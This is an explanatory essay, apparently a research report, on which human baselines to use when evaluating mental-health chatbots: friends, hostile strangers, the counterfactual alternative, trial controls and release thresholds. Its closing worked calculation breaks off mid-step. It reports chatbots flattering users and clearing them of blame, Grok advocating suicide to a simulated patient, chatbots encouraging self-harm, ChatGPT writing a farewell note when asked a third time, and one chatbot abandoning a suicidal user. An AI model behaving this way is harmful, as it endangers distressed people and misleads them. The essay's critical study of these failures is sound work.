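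The first uses 3,027 open-ended questions that people had already answered. The eight models validated the user's emotions in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for humans. They accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, compared with 60%, and used indirect language in 87%, compared with 20%. Cheng, Yu and colleagues don't treat the human answers as correct here, so the gaps show only that models differ from people.

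Unlike the first comparison, the second used human verdicts as the correct answer. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a quarrel or a dilemma and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because the park had no bins. The human reply blamed the poster, explaining that visitors to parks without bins should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up. On average, models cleared the poster in 42% of the cases where the top comment assigned blame, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%.

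*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), extended the work to 11 models. On open-ended questions, the human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it 47% more. The wording could mean a relative increase, which would put the models' rate at about 57%, or percentage points, which would put it at 86%. On 2,000 forum posts where the top comment had blamed the author, the models said the author was not at fault 51% of the time.

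Sycophancy of this kind can affect what people do next. In one of the experiments, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality. However, the other version had instructions to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so the experiment can't show how much harm sycophancy does compared with a fair-minded chatbot.

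### When the crowd is wrong

The 51% looks dramatic partly because the human rate on those posts is zero. That rate is based on the top comment, and the researchers kept only posts where the top comment blamed the post's author, so it had to be zero. An independent judge could disagree with the top comment only by being more lenient, so ordinary people would also look sycophantic on this test.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) showed 200 people posts from the same forum. Even when both the top comment and a model blamed the post's author, participants judged the author not to be in the wrong 27% of the time. Measured against these readers, the models' excess leniency would be closer to 24 percentage points than 51. This correction is rough because the two studies used different selections of posts. The 27% figure also comes only from cases where a model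 and the top comment agreed. Those cases were probably clearer than average, so readers might side with more authors across the full set.

A top comment also represents ordinary people poorly, because one person wrote it and that forum's readers preferred it to many others. Cheng, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their human replies, which came from top-voted comments and professional advice columnists, probably reflect American norms. The commenters and columnists also heard only one side of the quarrel.

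The crowd's tone is a separate problem. When Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite the top comments to acknowledge the poster's point of view while still assigning blame, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but standard measures scored the rewritten comments as more sycophantic. Readers rated the rewrites 1.5 points better on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. A developer who trains a chatbot to match the crowd's sycophancy score might therefore make it ruder without making it more honest.

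Whether a chatbot seems sycophantic also depends on the human baseline. The forum's members confront people because people come there to ask for a verdict, while the listeners on 7 Cups almost never confronted anyone. A chatbot that comforts someone after a quarrel without saying who was at fault may seem sycophantic compared with the forum's members but normal compared with the listeners.

Isley and colleagues avoid the crowd by comparing each model with itself. The model judges a dispute once as the user tells it and once in a neutral third-person version:

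Syc(π) = E[R(π(s₁), π(s₃))]

Here π is the model, s₁ is the user's version, s₃ is the neutral version, and E is the average over all disputes. R is 1 if the model blames the user more in the neutral version, 0 if it blames the user less, and ½ if its verdict doesn't change. A score of 0.5 means the model doesn't favour the user. Three leading models from 2026 scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, which is what a model would score if it softened its verdict for the user in 12% of disputes and kept the same verdict in the rest.

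This is good evidence that the newer models don't simply side with the user, at least in this kind of dispute. But a model that excused everybody would also score 0.5. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points to a test that could catch such a model, in which it is given both people's sides of a conflict. If it tells each of them that they were right, it has contradicted itself, which can be established without crowd judgments.

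### Whether a friend is the right comparison

The case for an ordinary-person baseline is that people often ask chatbots for everyday advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues note that personal advice and support is now one of the most common uses, and cite a survey in which 30% of teenagers said they talk to an AI instead of a person for serious conversations. Most requests for advice or support involve no emergency. For everyday advice, a friend who is kind but willing to disagree is a better model than a therapist. Someone who asks how to answer an awkward message from a sister, for example, wants what a sensible friend would offer, and would find a clinician's risk assessment intrusive.

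The comparison is less suitable once someone is in danger, because much of what a friend offers goes beyond what they say. A friend who knows that the person never complains may be alarmed by a complaint that a stranger would find ordinary. Friends can also visit. About two-thirds of the Australians at immediate risk said their helper had made sure they weren't left alone, which no chatbot can do by itself. A chatbot whose messages are as good as a friend's therefore gives less help overall. To make up for this, it would have to ask about danger more reliably than friends do and work harder to involve another person.

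Friends also make different mistakes from one another. If three friends each had a 42% chance of asking about suicide, and their chances were independent, at least one of them would ask about 80% of the time. A chatbot that misses a certain kind of remark will probably miss it again in later conversations, including those with other users. An error rate that is tolerable in one friend is more dangerous in a system that talks to millions of people.

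We forgive a friend who says the wrong thing because the friend is doing a favour, usually without training or warning. A company, by contrast, chooses to offer its product, can test it beforehand and gains when people come back. It may also have a financial reason not to fix sycophancy, since participants in both of Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiments were 13% more inclined to return to the sycophantic version.

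A developer can take these objections seriously without holding every conversation to a clinician's standard. The first aid guidelines are written for friends and relatives, and they set a higher standard than most friends and relatives meet. Of the Australians who had been suicidal and got help from someone close, more than half said they were never asked about suicide. The late-night reply about unpaid bills doesn't ask either, which is typical of a friend. But it falls short of the guidelines, under which a friend who suspects suicidal thoughts should ask about them directly.

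## Hostile strangers online

Friends who never ask about suicide usually mean well, but some strangers online mock people who write about it, accuse them of pretending, or urge them to go ahead. One argument is that if a distressed person might meet someone like this, a chatbot that is never cruel is already an improvement, and that it makes little sense to condemn it for falling short of a counsellor.

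Few people make the argument so bluntly, but some come close. Axios opened its report on Transluce's simulations by saying that leading models are far less likely than their predecessors to encourage suicide explicitly. That is real progress, but a model that avoids the worst possible reply may still not give a good one. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, makes a similar comparison for the opposite purpose, in effect likening the chatbot to the criminal stranger. He wants criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026).

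Almost any mainstream model passes this comparison most of the time, as the late-night reply about unpaid bills does.

### How common harmful replies are

The worst reply someone could get online is usually very different from the likely reply, especially where moderators are active. One Reddit community for people with suicidal thoughts has more than 516,000 members and eight active moderators, according to *Interpersonal Theory of Suicide as a Lens to Examine Suicidal Ideation* (2025). Its rules ban promoting suicide, trolling, guilt-tripping and "tough love". Researchers who collect comments later may miss the ones that moderators deleted, even if the person in distress had already read them.

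Phillips, Thakral and Mann (2026) studied another Reddit forum over two months in 2023. Of 175 posts that expressed suicidal ideas or intent, 158 (90%) received help, such as concern or a suggestion to seek treatment. But on 11 posts (6%), somebody suggested a method of suicide. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 4% to 11%. This rate is per post, so the share of replies that suggested a method was probably lower.

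A small share of comments can still affect a lot of people. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) classed 0.8% of all Reddit comments as toxic, but 55% of accounts had taken part in a thread that contained one. "Toxic" here covers bullying, threats and similar abuse on any subject, so neither figure measures how often people encourage suicide.

Rates look much higher where moderators don't step in, but researchers have mostly studied cases that ended in disaster. *Case study of posts before and after a suicide* (Westerlund, Hadlaczky and Wasserman, 2015) analysed a 2010 thread on a loosely moderated Swedish forum, in which a young man announced his suicide and then died. Other members posted 21 replies before his death. Seven encouraged him, two provoked him by calling him a fake, and seven, from three people, tried to dissuade him. The thread's moderator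 argued against interfering in other people's suicide plans. Of the 344 later messages that expressed an attitude to the death, 49% described it as tragic or shocking and 24% as exciting, interesting or funny.

Nine of the 21 replies (43%) were hostile. One thread isn't enough to estimate the rate of hostile replies across a forum with more than 50 million posts, and researchers studied this one because of how it ended.

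Research on live audiences has a similar problem. Phillips and Mann (2019), in *Suicide baiting in the internet era*, collected 26 cases of people threatening suicide on webcam. Viewers jeered or urged the person on in 11 cases (42%) and tried to discourage the person in 88%. The person carried out the threat in 92% of cases, so these cases were hardly typical. The 42% is also a share of audiences, not of individual viewers. If each of 55 viewers independently had only a 1% chance of jeering, at least one would jeer in 42% of cases.

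In online self-harm communities, the harm often comes from friendly people. *Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities* sorted 410 pieces of text from posts and replies by subject. The two largest categories were belonging (103 pieces) and medical care and harm management (102). Advice on treating a wound may prevent infection but may also make self-injury seem normal. An older study of self-injury forums, summarised in a *Correction* to a systematic review, found that 28.3% of posts involved informal support and 9.1% dealt with concealing self-injury.

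*A systematic review of the relationship between internet use, self-harm* gives a more favorable picture of support forums than their reputation might suggest. Nine of its 14 papers on forums reported a positive influence and five a mixed one. However, the nine positive papers represent only five independent studies, because five of them examined the same forum, which researchers had built.

Software can't easily detect harm that comes in a friendly tone. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) measured toxic language in eating-disorder communities instead of harmful content, which depends too much on context to identify reliably. On Twitter and Reddit, replies tended to be less toxic than the posts they answered. The software often flagged opponents of pro-anorexia content for swearing and insults, and it would probably have missed harmful advice given in kind words.

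### What the criminal law forbids

In England and Wales, encouraging suicide has been a statutory offence since 1961. Section 184 of the Online Safety Act 2023 created a separate offence of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, which came into force across the United Kingdom in January 2024. Prosecutors must show that the defendant did something capable of encouraging or assisting another person's serious self-harm and intended it to do so, but they don't have to show that anyone came to harm. Forwarding someone else's message can be enough, but the law does not treat the internet service that carries a message as its sender. The maximum sentence is five years.

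Tyler Webb, the first person charged under section 184, had urged a woman he met online to harm and then kill herself. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Prison term for 'legal first' prosecution* explains how prosecutors established his intent. Webb knew the woman was vulnerable because he had found her on a forum about mental health difficulties, and she had shown she would act on what he told her by harming herself at his request the first time they spoke. A recording of a later call showed him persisting. Webb admitted both offences and was sentenced to nine years and four months in prison, with 14 months for encouraging self-harm and the rest for encouraging suicide.

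Intent was also the disputed issue in the first jury trial under section 184, according to Foundry Chambers' *Kwame Sekyere Acts in The UK's First Trial of Encouraging Self-Harm*. The jury had to consider whether the defendant meant to encourage really serious harm. People in the UK can be prosecuted for encouraging the suicide of someone abroad. Reuters' *Man jailed in UK for encouraging US suicide via Discord chat platform* (2026) covers a British man who urged on a vulnerable 21-year-old in the United States during a video call. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 will replace section 184 with a new offence, but the change had not taken effect by August 2026.

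The United States has no single equivalent, because the states write most of its criminal law. Massachusetts had no statute against encouraging suicide in 2017, when a judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend by text and phone to go through with his suicide. Prosecutors had to prove that she acted wantonly or recklessly, not that she intended him to die. Minnesota had a statute, but its supreme court ruled in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) that banning advice or encouragement to commit suicide violated the right to free speech, though the state could still punish assistance. The defendant had posed online as a suicidal nurse, and a lower court later convicted him of assisting one suicide and attempting to assist another.

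### A floor but not a target

Hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that encouraged suicide, dared someone to attempt it or supplied a method. Hostile strangers do these things, so their behavior is useful for defining a minimum standard for chatbots, provided that evaluators consider what the strangers do and ignore how often they do it.

A product should also meet a higher minimum standard than the criminal law sets. Minnesota's court protected a person's right to speak, but a company still shouldn't sell a product that encourages suicide. Much online mockery is also legal, since the mocker may only want a laugh, but a developer can still forbid its chatbot to mock a suicidal user.

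The hostile stranger is a useless target because a reply can be free of cruelty and still miss the danger, omit any route to help or agree with a delusion. Good and mediocre models all pass, so the comparison can't help a developer choose between them or improve either. The worst stranger, like the best expert, also depends on how many people an evaluator samples, so anyone who searches long enough can find a stranger bad enough to make any product look good.

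The comparison also draws attention to hostility, but chatbots usually do harm in other ways. Liao and colleagues describe three cases in which harmful replies were warm and one in which the chatbot was openly hostile. In another, the chatbot was so attuned to the user's feelings that it deepened her dependence and made suicidal thoughts seem normal. They conclude that evaluators should ask whether a reply enables harm, not whether it is warm. Training a chatbot to be as unlike a troll as possible might make warm but harmful replies more common.

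The best argument for comparing chatbots with hostile strangers is that some suicidal people spend time in unmoderated online spaces. This argument assumes that they mostly meet cruelty there, but Westerlund and colleagues cite research in which people who went online for suicide-related reasons found open, unmoderated forums supportive, and talking to family or professionals less satisfying. Many of them presumably go to these forums because some strangers there are kind. For these users, a chatbot that is merely not cruel may be less supportive than the people they already talk to.

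### Whether chatbots have fallen below the floor

Some chatbots have encouraged or facilitated self-harm, both in tests and in real conversations. In the logs analyzed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, chatbots did so after 9.9% (about seven) of the 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal or self-harm thoughts. The logs came from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them, so the rate can't be applied to users in general. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. They checked the 69 user messages by hand but used a language model to classify the chatbots' replies. Its agreement with human raters was moderate across all categories combined (a kappa of 0.566), so some of the seven replies may be misclassified.

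At least one mainstream model also fell below the floor in a 2026 test. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports on a preprint from the City University of New York and King's College London that tested five models with a simulated patient who had symptoms of psychosis. Grok advocated the patient's suicide, while Claude and GPT-5.2 recognised the warning signs and tried to draw the patient back from the delusion.

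Other results depend on what the floor covers. In Liao and colleagues' study, Claude and GPT-5.5 asked the simulated teenager about suicidal intent in their first response, but their "high-intensity harm" rates were 8–12% and 10–23%. Some of this harm may not resemble a hostile stranger's, since the study's list of harmful behaviours includes milder faults such as deflection. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), Replika gave no harmful replies in a scenario about active suicidal thoughts. A floor that covered only suicide would have missed that 26.6% of its replies to a user with an eating disorder were harmful, often because it treated disordered behaviour as responsible or disciplined.

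Chatbots can also give dangerous information without encouraging anyone. PsyPost describes a 2025 study in which 13 clinicians rated how risky it would be to directly answer each of 30 questions about suicide. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every question 100 times. ChatGPT answered the high-risk questions directly 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. Those models are now out of date, but newer ones still sometimes help with suicide-related writing. Axios reports that they may do so in the same response that tells the user to seek support.

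Court filings contain graver claims, but a filing gives only one side's account. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* reports that families allege chatbots from Google and OpenAI encouraged self-harm, which both companies deny. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) describes a suit by a Canadian mother who blames ChatGPT for her daughter's suicide. OpenAI said its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the allegation, because a chatbot can recommend help in 50 messages and encourage suicide in the next. A complete transcript could show what the chatbot wrote, but not that its words caused a death.

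### Whether a product can intend harm

The section 184 offence requires both a communication capable of encouraging self-harm and intent. A chatbot's reply can meet the first requirement, but intent has no obvious counterpart in a product. Jared Moore, the lead researcher on the chat-log study, told Stanford HAI that the problem is less an evil AI than a miscalibrated social calculus. Models tend to prolong conversations and defer to the user, and they have no way to slow a conversation that is spiralling.

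Prosecutors can't observe a person's intent directly either, so they inferred Webb's from what he knew and what he did next. A chatbot transcript could show much the same sequence, in which the user says they are suicidal, acts on a suggestion and comes back, and the chatbot continues as before. This would be strong evidence that a person wanted the harm, but it is much weaker evidence about a chatbot, because a sycophantic model will go along with almost anything, including a bad business plan.

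The company's state of mind may matter more. A developer presumably doesn't want its users to die, but it can be reckless, which roughly means knowingly running a serious risk. If its own tests show that a model sometimes encourages suicide and it releases the model unchanged, it is closer to Carter than to someone who wrote a clumsy message. Uthmeier's proposal targets companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings, and appears to base liability on that control rather than on a wish to do harm.

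An evaluator judging a chatbot's reply can ignore intent. Criminal law requires intent partly so that people don't go to prison for careless or misunderstood words. That risk doesn't arise when a chatbot's reply is failed, so the evaluator need only ask whether the reply could encourage or assist serious harm. This makes the minimum standard for chatbots stricter than the criminal law is for people, which is reasonable because a developer can test for such replies before any user sees one.

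## The help the user would otherwise have had

Assessors can compare a chatbot with clinicians, crisis-line workers, friends or strangers, but a given user might never have turned to any of them. An assessor who uses the counterfactual baseline therefore compares the chatbot with whatever help, if any, that user would have had without it.

The alternative might be a therapist, a place on a waiting list, a search engine, a friend or silence. Nobody can know which one a particular user would have chosen, so the assessor has to average over them:

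Δ = C − Σ wᵢAᵢ

Here C is the user's expected outcome with the chatbot, Aᵢ is the expected outcome with alternative i, and wᵢ is the probability that the user would have chosen that alternative. The weights add up to 1. If Δ is positive, the chatbot helps. C has to include any human help the user still gets, since people can talk to both a chatbot and a friend.

In an invented example, the outcome is the share of users whose crisis eases within a week, and it is 55% for everyone who uses the chatbot. Without the chatbot, isolated users would mostly have told no one, while connected users would mostly have gone to a friend or a therapist.

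| Alternative | Crisis eases | Weight for isolated users | Weight for connected users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, including time on a waiting list | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| Search engine | 45% | 20% | 10% |
| Friend | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Therapist | 75% | 0% | 40% |

Without the chatbot, the crisis would have eased for 43% of isolated users (28 + 9 + 6) and 62.5% of connected ones (4 + 4.5 + 24 + 30). So the chatbot, giving both groups the same replies, raises that share by 12 percentage points for isolated users and lowers it by 7.5 for connected ones.

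The chatbot's overall effect depends on what share of its users are isolated. Among 1,000 users, 600 of them isolated, 72 more isolated users get through the week with the chatbot than without it, and 30 fewer connected users do, a net gain of 42. If fewer than about 38% of users were isolated, the chatbot would do more harm than good. Even without becoming better at comforting people, it could stop harming connected users by getting more of them to call the friend or therapist they would have called without it.

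### What is known about the weights

Professional mental health care is scarce. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 58% of people with clinical-level mental health problems seek no professional help and that waits for services average more than three months. Even in high-income countries, only 23% of people with depression get minimally adequate treatment, compared with 8% in poorer countries.

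These numbers justify a low weight on "therapist" for many users, but they don't show how many would have had no help at all, because someone without a therapist may still get help from a sister. Jorm and colleagues surveyed Australians with mental health problems and found that someone had tried to help most of them. More therapists wouldn't reach everyone who goes without care, because people also have other reasons for not seeking it. Kuta and colleagues found that these include seeing little need for care, wanting to handle problems alone and being too busy.

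Many people now use chatbots for support. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which 3 in 10 American adults used digital tools for mental health, a category broader than chatbots. It also cites a 2026 study in *JAMA Pediatrics* that put the share among teenagers and young adults as high as 1 in 5. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) cites research that found language models to be among the most commonly used mental health resources for American adolescents, young adults and adults with a diagnosis. People with a diagnosis have generally seen a clinician at some point, so an assessor can't assume that they would have had no help without the chatbot.

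Surveys of users' reasons also don't show what help users would otherwise have had. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that people feel they are a burden to others, which Varadarajan and colleagues also found, and that a chatbot is free, always available and doesn't judge. Without a chatbot, someone who feels like a burden might have told no one, or might have told a friend after a few weeks because they couldn't bear the distress any longer. In the second case, a chatbot that makes the distress just bearable could delay or prevent that conversation.

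No study appears to have measured how often chatbots replace human help and how often they lead people to it. Teenagers who say they talk to an AI instead of a person are describing replacement, but they can't be sure what they would have done without the AI. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes interviews with 18 American adults about how chatbots compare with their other support, and a four-week diary study with eight participants. All of them already used a language model at least weekly for their mental health, so the study has no comparison group.

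The weights may also vary between conversations with the same person. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) studies how people in Britain with mental health conditions separate everyday support from problems that call for human care. Someone who draws that line might use a chatbot in place of a search engine one day and in place of a therapist another.

A trial could directly measure how much a chatbot replaces other help by giving one to a random half of its participants and counting how often people in each half contact friends, therapists and crisis lines. Researchers could easily add this count to trials they already run.

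### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 when she died by suicide in February 2025. She was living with her supportive parents and had a therapist and a close friend. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression. None of them knew she was suicidal. Months later, her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had set up to act as a therapist called Harry.

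She was already seeing a therapist, but the sessions couldn't address what she kept out of them. An assessor who knew only her circumstances would have weighted "therapist" too heavily. The formula requires the probability that she would have confided in someone, which can't be inferred from her access to care.

Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, has given two answers to that question. She told Scripps News, in *Families and lawmakers grapple* (2025), that we "won't and can't know" whether her daughter would have been more inclined to confide in a person. In 2026 she told NPR that without the chatbot more would probably have spilled over into her daughter's relationships with real people, and that her daughter might be alive. Reiley knew her daughter and has read the log, so her judgement deserves weight. But the log records only what Rottenberg told ChatGPT, and no one can establish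 whether she would have been more inclined to confide in a person, as Reiley first said.

Accounts also differ on whether ChatGPT referred her to help. Scripps News reports that her prompt told it not to, and that it seems to have complied. NPR, which has the log, quotes a reply that recommended a therapist and gave the number of the 988 crisis line. In her essay *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025), Reiley grants that Harry said many of the right things but argues that it catered to her daughter's impulse to hide the worst.

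NPR showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity. She thought ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. It could also have told her that many people in her position had found someone to trust when they had thought it impossible. A chatbot that did this well would make a user more likely to confide in a person, however likely that was at the start.

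### A trial's control group is a choice of baseline

Clinical trials estimate Δ by comparing people who get a treatment with a control group who don't. The control group represents the alternative to the treatment, so researchers set the baseline by choosing what that group receives. It may be nothing, a booklet, another chatbot or a person. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2025 pilot trial that compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), a study of simulated therapy, used controls that included written self-help material and a deliberately harmful chatbot.

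The best-known trial compared Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, with a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) says that 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders used the chatbot while 104 others waited. Dartmouth reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people with depression, and the senior researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, compares the results to those of outpatient therapy.

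The 51% is a before-and-after figure, and people on the waiting list improved too. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial, reports that scores on a 27-point depression scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it after four weeks, and by 7.9 and 4.2 after eight weeks. By then, people who were only waiting had improved more than half as much as those using Therabot. The 3.7-point difference is a real benefit compared with waiting. The comparison with outpatient therapy is much weaker, because no one in the trial was assigned to a therapist and patients in other studies may have differed in many ways.

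The trial also tested the chatbot together with staff supervision. Staff read Therabot's replies after they went out, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff intervened about once per thousand messages, or roughly once for every four participants. Someone talking to an ordinary chatbot at home has no such supervision. Michael Heinz, who led the study, said that no generative AI was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health.

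A later trial shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) randomised 263 Swedish adults to six groups. Five groups took a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, and the sixth was on a waiting list. Of the five, two received weekly written feedback from an AI, two received it from human therapists, and one received none. A psychologist approved every AI message before it was sent and changed none of them. The table gives the differences between groups in social anxiety at the end, on a scale from 0 to 68.

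| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All five course groups, compared with the waiting list | 13.6 points better | 9.3 to 18.0 better |
| Course with feedback, compared with the course alone | 1.0 point worse | 4.7 better to 6.6 worse |
| AI feedback, compared with human feedback | 1.2 points worse | 3.6 better to 5.9 worse |

A company could truthfully advertise that a course with AI feedback works much better than waiting, although people who took the course without feedback did about as well. The comparison with human therapists is inconclusive because the interval extends beyond 3.3 points, the most by which Hlynsson and colleagues had decided in advance that AI feedback could be worse and still be acceptable. They had planned for 480 participants, and only 20 of the 44 people in the group without feedback supplied final scores, so there could easily be a moderate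 difference that the last two rows don't show.

In a smaller pilot, Kuta and colleagues compared a therapy app called ChatMind with two baselines, ordinary ChatGPT and no intervention, among 147 adults over three weeks. Both chatbots reduced depression by nearly half a standard deviation more than no intervention on one of two depression scales, with no significant effects on the other outcomes. The researchers had asked the control group not to use any chatbot for psychological help. This made the chatbots' effect easier to isolate but the comparison less realistic, because outside a trial someone without the app can simply open ChatGPT. The app performed about as well as ChatGPT, with no detectable added benefit.

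Reviews that pool many trials give this pattern some support. They report effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between groups in standard deviations, with negative values meaning fewer symptoms. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with university students, found a *g* of −0.41 for depression against inactive or low-intensity controls. It found no reliable effect against other conversational programs, but there were only two comparisons and the interval ran from −0.58 to 0.91, so the chatbots could have done moderately better or much worse.

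Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) pooled 29 trials in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* and found a larger effect on depression, −0.55, which shrank to −0.32 at follow-up. They examined whether the type of control group changed the results, but the significant influences they highlight are patients' clinical profiles and the share of women. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 20 trials of generative AI, which found an effect of only −0.21. A more cautious calculation gave an interval that included zero, and 14 of the trials had a high risk of bias.

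This evidence is of little use for judging outcomes among suicidal users, because researchers usually exclude them. Therabot's registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*, excludes people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. Hlynsson and colleagues excluded anyone at significant risk of suicide. The pilot in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* excluded anyone who had had suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. These precautions are reasonable, but they leave C unknown for the users whose safety is most in question.

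### What a referral is worth

A developer worried about that unknown might tell its chatbot to give a crisis number and stop. In Hepburn's *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, describes chatbots doing roughly this. When Hepburn typed that she was suicidal and needed help, a chatbot running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now long superseded, gave only a notice that she had reached her message limit.

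Judd and colleagues found that OLMo-2-32b withdrew more gradually. The model nearly always expressed empathy and urged the client to seek support, though only 41% of its replies named a specific resource. It acknowledged the risk more often as the client made more disclosures, but when the seventh disclosure was about past self-harm, the model had an estimated 0.8% chance of inviting the client to keep talking.

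Judd and colleagues argue that people who chose a chatbot to avoid stigma may see this withdrawal as further stigma and stop looking for help. They also cite a review of nearly 50 years of trials in which treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. Therapists acted as the clients in their own study, so it can't show how real users would react.

The figures in the invented example show what is at stake. Suppose that a share f of users follow the referral and do as well as they would with a therapist, while the rest fall back on silence. If the chatbot gives the number and ends the conversation, the crisis eases for this share of users:

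75f + 40(1 − f)

Giving the number and ending the conversation beats the chatbot's usual 55% only if f, the share of users who follow the referral, is above 43%. If the chatbot gives the number and keeps talking, users who don't follow the referral still have its help, so 55% of them get through the week instead of 40%. If 20% of users follow the referral, 47% of all users get through the week when the chatbot ends the conversation and 59% when it continues. Ending the conversation could still be better if it persuaded many more people to call. Developers would need to know f under each policy, and evidence on it is scarce. NPR could not establish whether Rottenberg ever contacted 988. The 75% figure for referrals may also be too high, since many crisis centres say they are understaffed.

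OpenAI has tried to reduce the need for users to seek human contact themselves. Since May 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to name a trusted contact, who must agree to the role. If the system detects talk of suicide or self-harm, trained staff review the case and may send the contact a short alert without the transcript. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, called the feature a small step in the right direction. Users can avoid it by using a second account, and they may become more distressed if the person they choose declines. Wilcox would rather have a trained person join the conversation. OpenAI did not tell NPR how many people have signed up.

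### "Better than nothing"

Supporters of mental health chatbots often say that they are better than nothing. Jacobson argues more carefully that nothing replaces in-person care, but that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Therapists can't treat them all, and many wouldn't see a therapist anyway. Almost three-quarters of the people given Therabot had no other treatment. They improved more than people who waited, and some used it in the middle of the night.

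The argument is strongest when applied to the harm that caution can do. If regulators or courts hold every chatbot to a therapist's standard, the easiest response for a developer is to refuse to discuss distress at all. Connected users could then go back to their friends and therapists, but isolated users would again have no one to talk to. In the invented example, 72 people would lose a better week so that 30 could be spared harm. Nobody would notice those 72, because people who are turned away and tell no one leave no transcript for a journalist or a lawyer to find.

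This is a good argument against banning or crippling a chatbot if it really does help people on balance. But people can also use it to excuse failures that the developer could have avoided. The late-night reply about unpaid bills may be better than nothing, but the same reply with a question about suicide would probably be better still. When a developer decides how its chatbot should respond, the relevant comparison is with the best version it could reasonably build, rather than with silence. ChatGPT twice refused to write a farewell note for Rottenberg and then wrote it when she asked a third time. Any good the earlier conversations did her didn't depend on that reply.

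An average benefit also doesn't compensate the people who are worse off. The 30 connected users in the example gain nothing when the 72 isolated users benefit. A developer that knows about both groups can try to treat them differently, for instance by asking early on whether the user has someone to talk to.

However, some repairs can also do harm. A chatbot that asks about suicide at the first complaint, or keeps steering people towards a therapist they have decided not to tell, may drive away isolated users who have nowhere else to go. Developers therefore have to test each repair on the users it might drive away as well as those it is meant to protect, and count how many stop using the chatbot.

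## Turning a baseline into a release threshold

A developer that knows the human failure rate still has to set a release threshold. If crisis workers mishandle 15% of calls (15.6% fell below minimum standards in 2003 and 2004), the developer has to decide whether its chatbot may fail 15% of the time, or 17%, or must do better than people. It also has to decide how much testing is enough and whether all failures should count equally.

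### A pass mark for ordinary failures

Drug researchers have a similar problem when a new treatment is cheaper or easier to take than the old one and doesn't need to work better. They use a non-inferiority test to check that the new treatment is worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance. They start by assuming that it is worse by at least that margin, and they need enough evidence to reject that assumption. A developer using this test therefore can't pass by testing too few conversations to find a difference.

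Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* gives a formula for the number of cases needed in each group:

n = f × [πₛ(100 − πₛ) + πₑ(100 − πₑ)] / (πₛ − πₑ − d)²

Here πₛ is the true success rate of the standard option (the counsellors), πₑ is that of the new one (the chatbot), and d is the margin, all in percent. The factor f depends on the significance level and the power. With one-sided 5% significance, a chatbot worse than the counsellors by exactly the margin has a 5% chance of passing, and with 80% power, a chatbot as good as expected has an 80% chance. Together these make f about 6.18.

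Suppose that counsellors and the chatbot both fail 15% of the time and the margin is 2 points:

1. Both succeed 85% of the time, so the top of the fraction is 85 × 15 + 85 × 15 = 2,550.
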